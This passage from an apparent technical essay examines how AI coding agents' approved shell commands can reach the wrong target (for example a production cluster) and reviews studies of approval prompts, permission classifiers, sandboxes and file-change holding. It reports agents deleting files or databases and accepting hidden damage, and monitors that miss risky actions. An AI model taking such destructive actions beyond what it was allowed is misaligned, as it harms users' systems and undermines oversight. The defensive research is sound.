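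Adding the missing fact to the check didn't always help. The researchers extended the file deletion to check for new references, but the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials when another program was partway through adding one. The deletion stopped only after both programs had to take turns using the same lock.

### The same checks for a shell command

ShiftGuard's operations specify their target and run on one known database. The study therefore varies the state of the target, whereas shell-context drift changes which target a command reaches. No one approves the operations, and the researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so the percentages don't predict how often either check would go wrong in ordinary work.

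The trade-off still applies to Dana's `kubectl delete -f app.yaml`. A harness could hash the `kubectl` settings file and refuse to run the command if the file has changed. That would catch a switch to `prod`, but it would also refuse after Dana had merely added another test cluster to the file. A fact check would look only at the current cluster:

```
test "$(kubectl config current-context)" = staging &&
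kubectl delete -f app.yaml
```

This version ignores the new test cluster and stops if the current one is `prod`. It would miss a change to what the name `staging` refers to, which the hash would catch. (Prisma's version marker has a similar blind spot, since it checks a database's structure and not which database it is.)

Unlike OpenClaw's binding, the fact check can also help if Dana was wrong from the start, an advantage that ShiftGuard doesn't measure. The test above compares `staging`, the context Dana expected, with the context in which the command runs, so it catches a hidden context as well as one that changed during the wait.

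The test and the deletion are separate steps, as with ShiftGuard's separate check, so the state can change between them. When the researchers forced a change into that gap, ShiftGuard's check did no better than no check, but it did well when changes came at random times. With sixteen programs changing records and a 0.3-second pause before each action, up to 66.0 percent of unchecked changes were unsafe. With the separate check, the figure was at most 0.2 percent across the timed tests. A check immediately before the command is probably good enough for accidental drift, but not for an attacker who can choose when to make the change.

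Claude Code already makes some checks of this kind in auto mode, where a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier sees the repository's git status before a command such as `git reset --hard`, and checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push. The announcement mentions no similar check of the current cluster or cloud account.

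A refusal should also include the reason. Zheng and colleagues examined what models did after 1,839 blocked operations, none of which was safe to repeat. Models that learned only that the version had changed, and got a possibly outdated copy of the record, tried again 48.2 percent of the time. When models got the current record and the specific condition that had failed, they tried again 1.6 percent of the time. These were small models, and larger ones may respond differently to the vaguer message.

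### Smaller gains in an earlier benchmark

Lilienthal and Hong had tested defenses for this gap a year earlier, in August 2025. They took 97 simulated office tasks from an existing benchmark and kept the 66 that need at least two steps and don't involve planted instructions. They judged by hand that 56 of these had an opening, meaning one step reads something, such as a calendar, and a later step assumes it hasn't changed.

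They tried three defenses with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of plans with an opening from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of steps detected 25 percent of the openings in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14 percent in the agent's actual plans.
- Merging the two steps into one tool cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the simulated Slack tasks.

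With all three in place, the share of executed runs with an opening fell from 12 percent to 8 percent. If those are shares of the 66 tasks, the difference is about three tasks. The researchers also don't explain why so few executed runs had an opening when the agent had planned one in 55 tasks, so this result deserves little weight. They counted openings but didn't measure any resulting harm.

The useful idea for shell commands is merging the check with the command, as the `current-context` test above does. No harness can eliminate the time a person takes to answer a prompt, so the check has to come after the approval.

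### What 290 reports say about damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without a known effect. They then assigned causes, and a report could have several:

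| Source of the problem | Reports | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | A wrong action (130); an instruction it didn't follow (56) |
| The harness | 218 | A safeguard that failed (147); a policy too rigid for the task (130) |
| The user's review | 105 | Automatic approval (80); a prompt that didn't show the effect (31) |

Drift has no category of its own. Some cases may be among the 31 uninformative prompts, or among the 52 reports in which a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect. The totals don't distinguish, for example, a command run in the wrong folder from a script containing destructive code. Dramatic losses are also more likely to be reported publicly, so even a separate count wouldn't show how often drift happens.

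The researchers built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's file changes until the user accepts them and shows the agent a list of changes after each command. They tested it on eleven tasks in which a routine command also did hidden damage. Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. It accepted the damage as normal in the other three, including one where a deployment script deleted the source folder, but YoloFS was still holding those changes for the user to accept or reject.

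On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rates were almost the same. A script answered the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would read the list of changes.

This is promising for local drift, because if a command created its folder tree in `repo-a` instead of `repo-b`, the list would include the real paths. But YoloFS can hold back only file changes, so when `kubectl` sends a deletion to a cluster, the cluster carries it out immediately.

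### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to keep a shell command's text fixed while changing the working directory, variables or credentials between approval and execution. *AuthorityLens* (2026) includes tasks that ask an agent to read or set environment variables, PATH and aliases, but these tasks don't show whether an approval remains valid after those settings change.

The closest study is *Shall We Approve?*, in which Wu and colleagues kept the command the same and varied the code it called. When their AI approver saw only the command, harm occurred in 44.1 percent of dangerous tasks, and the approver blocked 52.0 percent of harmless ones. Giving it the full conversation reduced harm to 17.6 percent but increased the share of harmless tasks blocked to 61.8 percent. When it could also see what the command had done in a sandbox, it blocked only 1.0 percent of harmless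 tasks, and harm fell further.

The conversation didn't contain the fact that distinguished the two versions of each task, so reading more of it mostly made the approver more suspicious. The same would presumably happen with drift if the prompt explained the command at greater length but didn't name the cluster it would reach.

Running the command in a sandbox first works less well when the target is remote. The researchers turned off network access in their sandbox, so a trial run of Dana's deletion could at most show which address `kubectl` tried to contact. The harness would then have to run the command again with network access, and the current cluster could change between the two runs.

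### How closely people read approval prompts

Showing the context in the prompt helps only if people read it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts; it had earlier reported 93 percent. Most of the commands were probably fine, but the same users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more critically.

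Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Testers in a practice environment also had little to lose, so people may do better with their own files. But the danger in these tests was in the command's text, whereas drift leaves the text looking normal. The classifier's 89 percent doesn't apply to drift either. In *Shall We Approve?*, where the damage was hidden in a called tool, 62.7 percent of dangerous tasks still ended in harm under Claude Code's auto mode, though the classifier was an OpenAI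 model.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64 percent said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 percent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 18 interviews and 115 survey responses, is a little more encouraging. Developers said that the environment in which an agent runs affects what they allow, but they can take it into account only if they know what it is.

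People without a software background also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants set standing rules for a simulated agent. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that ran under these rules, participants had approved 133 at a prompt.

### Would more context in the prompt help?

The best evidence that it would comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's office tasks, such as sending a file. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

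| Content of the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Valid requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers given more information approved fewer unsafe requests, but also slightly fewer valid ones. The difference between the last two rows could be chance. Some of the unsafe requests had a forbidden recipient, the closest case in these studies to a wrong target. Volunteers still approved 7 of 40 visibly unsafe requests when shown the combined effect, compared with 10 of 40 when shown the log.

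Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, so volunteers had good reason to stay alert. A developer may see hundreds of harmless prompts before a harmful one, which is closer to the situation of Anthropic's testers. Volunteers also took 22 seconds longer per decision with the log than with the short description, which adds up to about 37 minutes a day at a hundred prompts. Clearer presentation may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that spelled out an agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

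None of these studies measured whether people notice that a familiar command would run in a different folder, cluster or account. Still, a harness should probably show a little context when it matters, rather than all of it every time. Dana doesn't need the cluster's name for `ls`. For a deletion, a line such as "cluster: prod (previous command: staging)" would draw attention to what had changed. The harness would have to look up the value itself and check it again after Dana answers.

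### What a misdirected command can reach

Isolating the agent in a sandbox limits the files, network addresses and credentials available to its commands, so a command with the wrong target often fails even if no one notices the drift.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid approval fatigue, using its sandbox or turning off prompts altogether, and calls the second unsafe in most situations. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and a sandboxed Claude Code automatically approve operations inside the sandbox and ask only when one would cross its boundary. Users therefore see fewer prompts, and the remaining ones are more likely to matter.

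Suppose Dana's agent runs in a sandbox with its own copy of the project, its own home folder and a login that works only on `staging`. Two of the six changes in the first section led to the live website, one through `KUBECONFIG` and the other through the active cluster and account. Neither could do so from the sandbox, which doesn't contain the production settings or login. Dana's alias for `kubectl` would be missing too, and another agent's `git checkout` would affect a different copy of the project. But if the agent ran the command in the wrong folder, it could still delete the billing service on `staging`.

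This protection also works when the approver is mistaken, as Grigorev was about `terraform destroy`. An agent without permission to delete the live database would have received an error.

### What the sandbox leaves exposed

The agent needs something to work on, and whatever Dana puts in the sandbox for that purpose remains at risk.

If the sandbox uses Dana's real project folder instead of a copy, a misdirected `git reset --hard` still wipes uncommitted edits. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents deleting project files that a sandbox had left writable. The folder may also contain login details. The agent could still have wiped the production database from a sandbox that included Wisp's leftover worktree and allowed network access.

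An agent can commit from a git worktree only if the sandbox lets it write to the main repository's Git data, and a misdirected command can then move any branch in that repository. Giving the agent a separate clone avoids this, although an agent that can push may still change branches on the server.

Separate copies can also introduce drift. Claude Code's cloud sessions clone the current branch from GitHub, not from the user's machine, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If Dana has fixed `app.yaml` but hasn't pushed the commit, the agent works with the old file.

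An agent that has to update the live website needs a login that can change it. However narrow or short-lived that login is, the sandbox can't distinguish the intended change from a misdirected one, or undo a request that has already left it. For high-stakes changes to production, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

Sandboxes often block legitimate work, such as builds and test suites, and Anthropic describes its own as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. Many harnesses therefore offer to rerun a failed command without the sandbox. Codex made this offer in the YoloFS tests, with a prompt that showed the command but not its hidden effects.

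This second run is especially prone to drift because it deliberately changes the execution context while the command text stays the same. Suppose `kubectl delete -f app.yaml` fails in the sandbox because the network is off. Codex asks to run the command outside, and Dana, who knows the sandbox was set up for `staging`, agrees. Outside, `kubectl` reads the settings in Dana's home folder, where the current cluster may be `prod`. The approval prompt should therefore show the target the command will have outside the sandbox.
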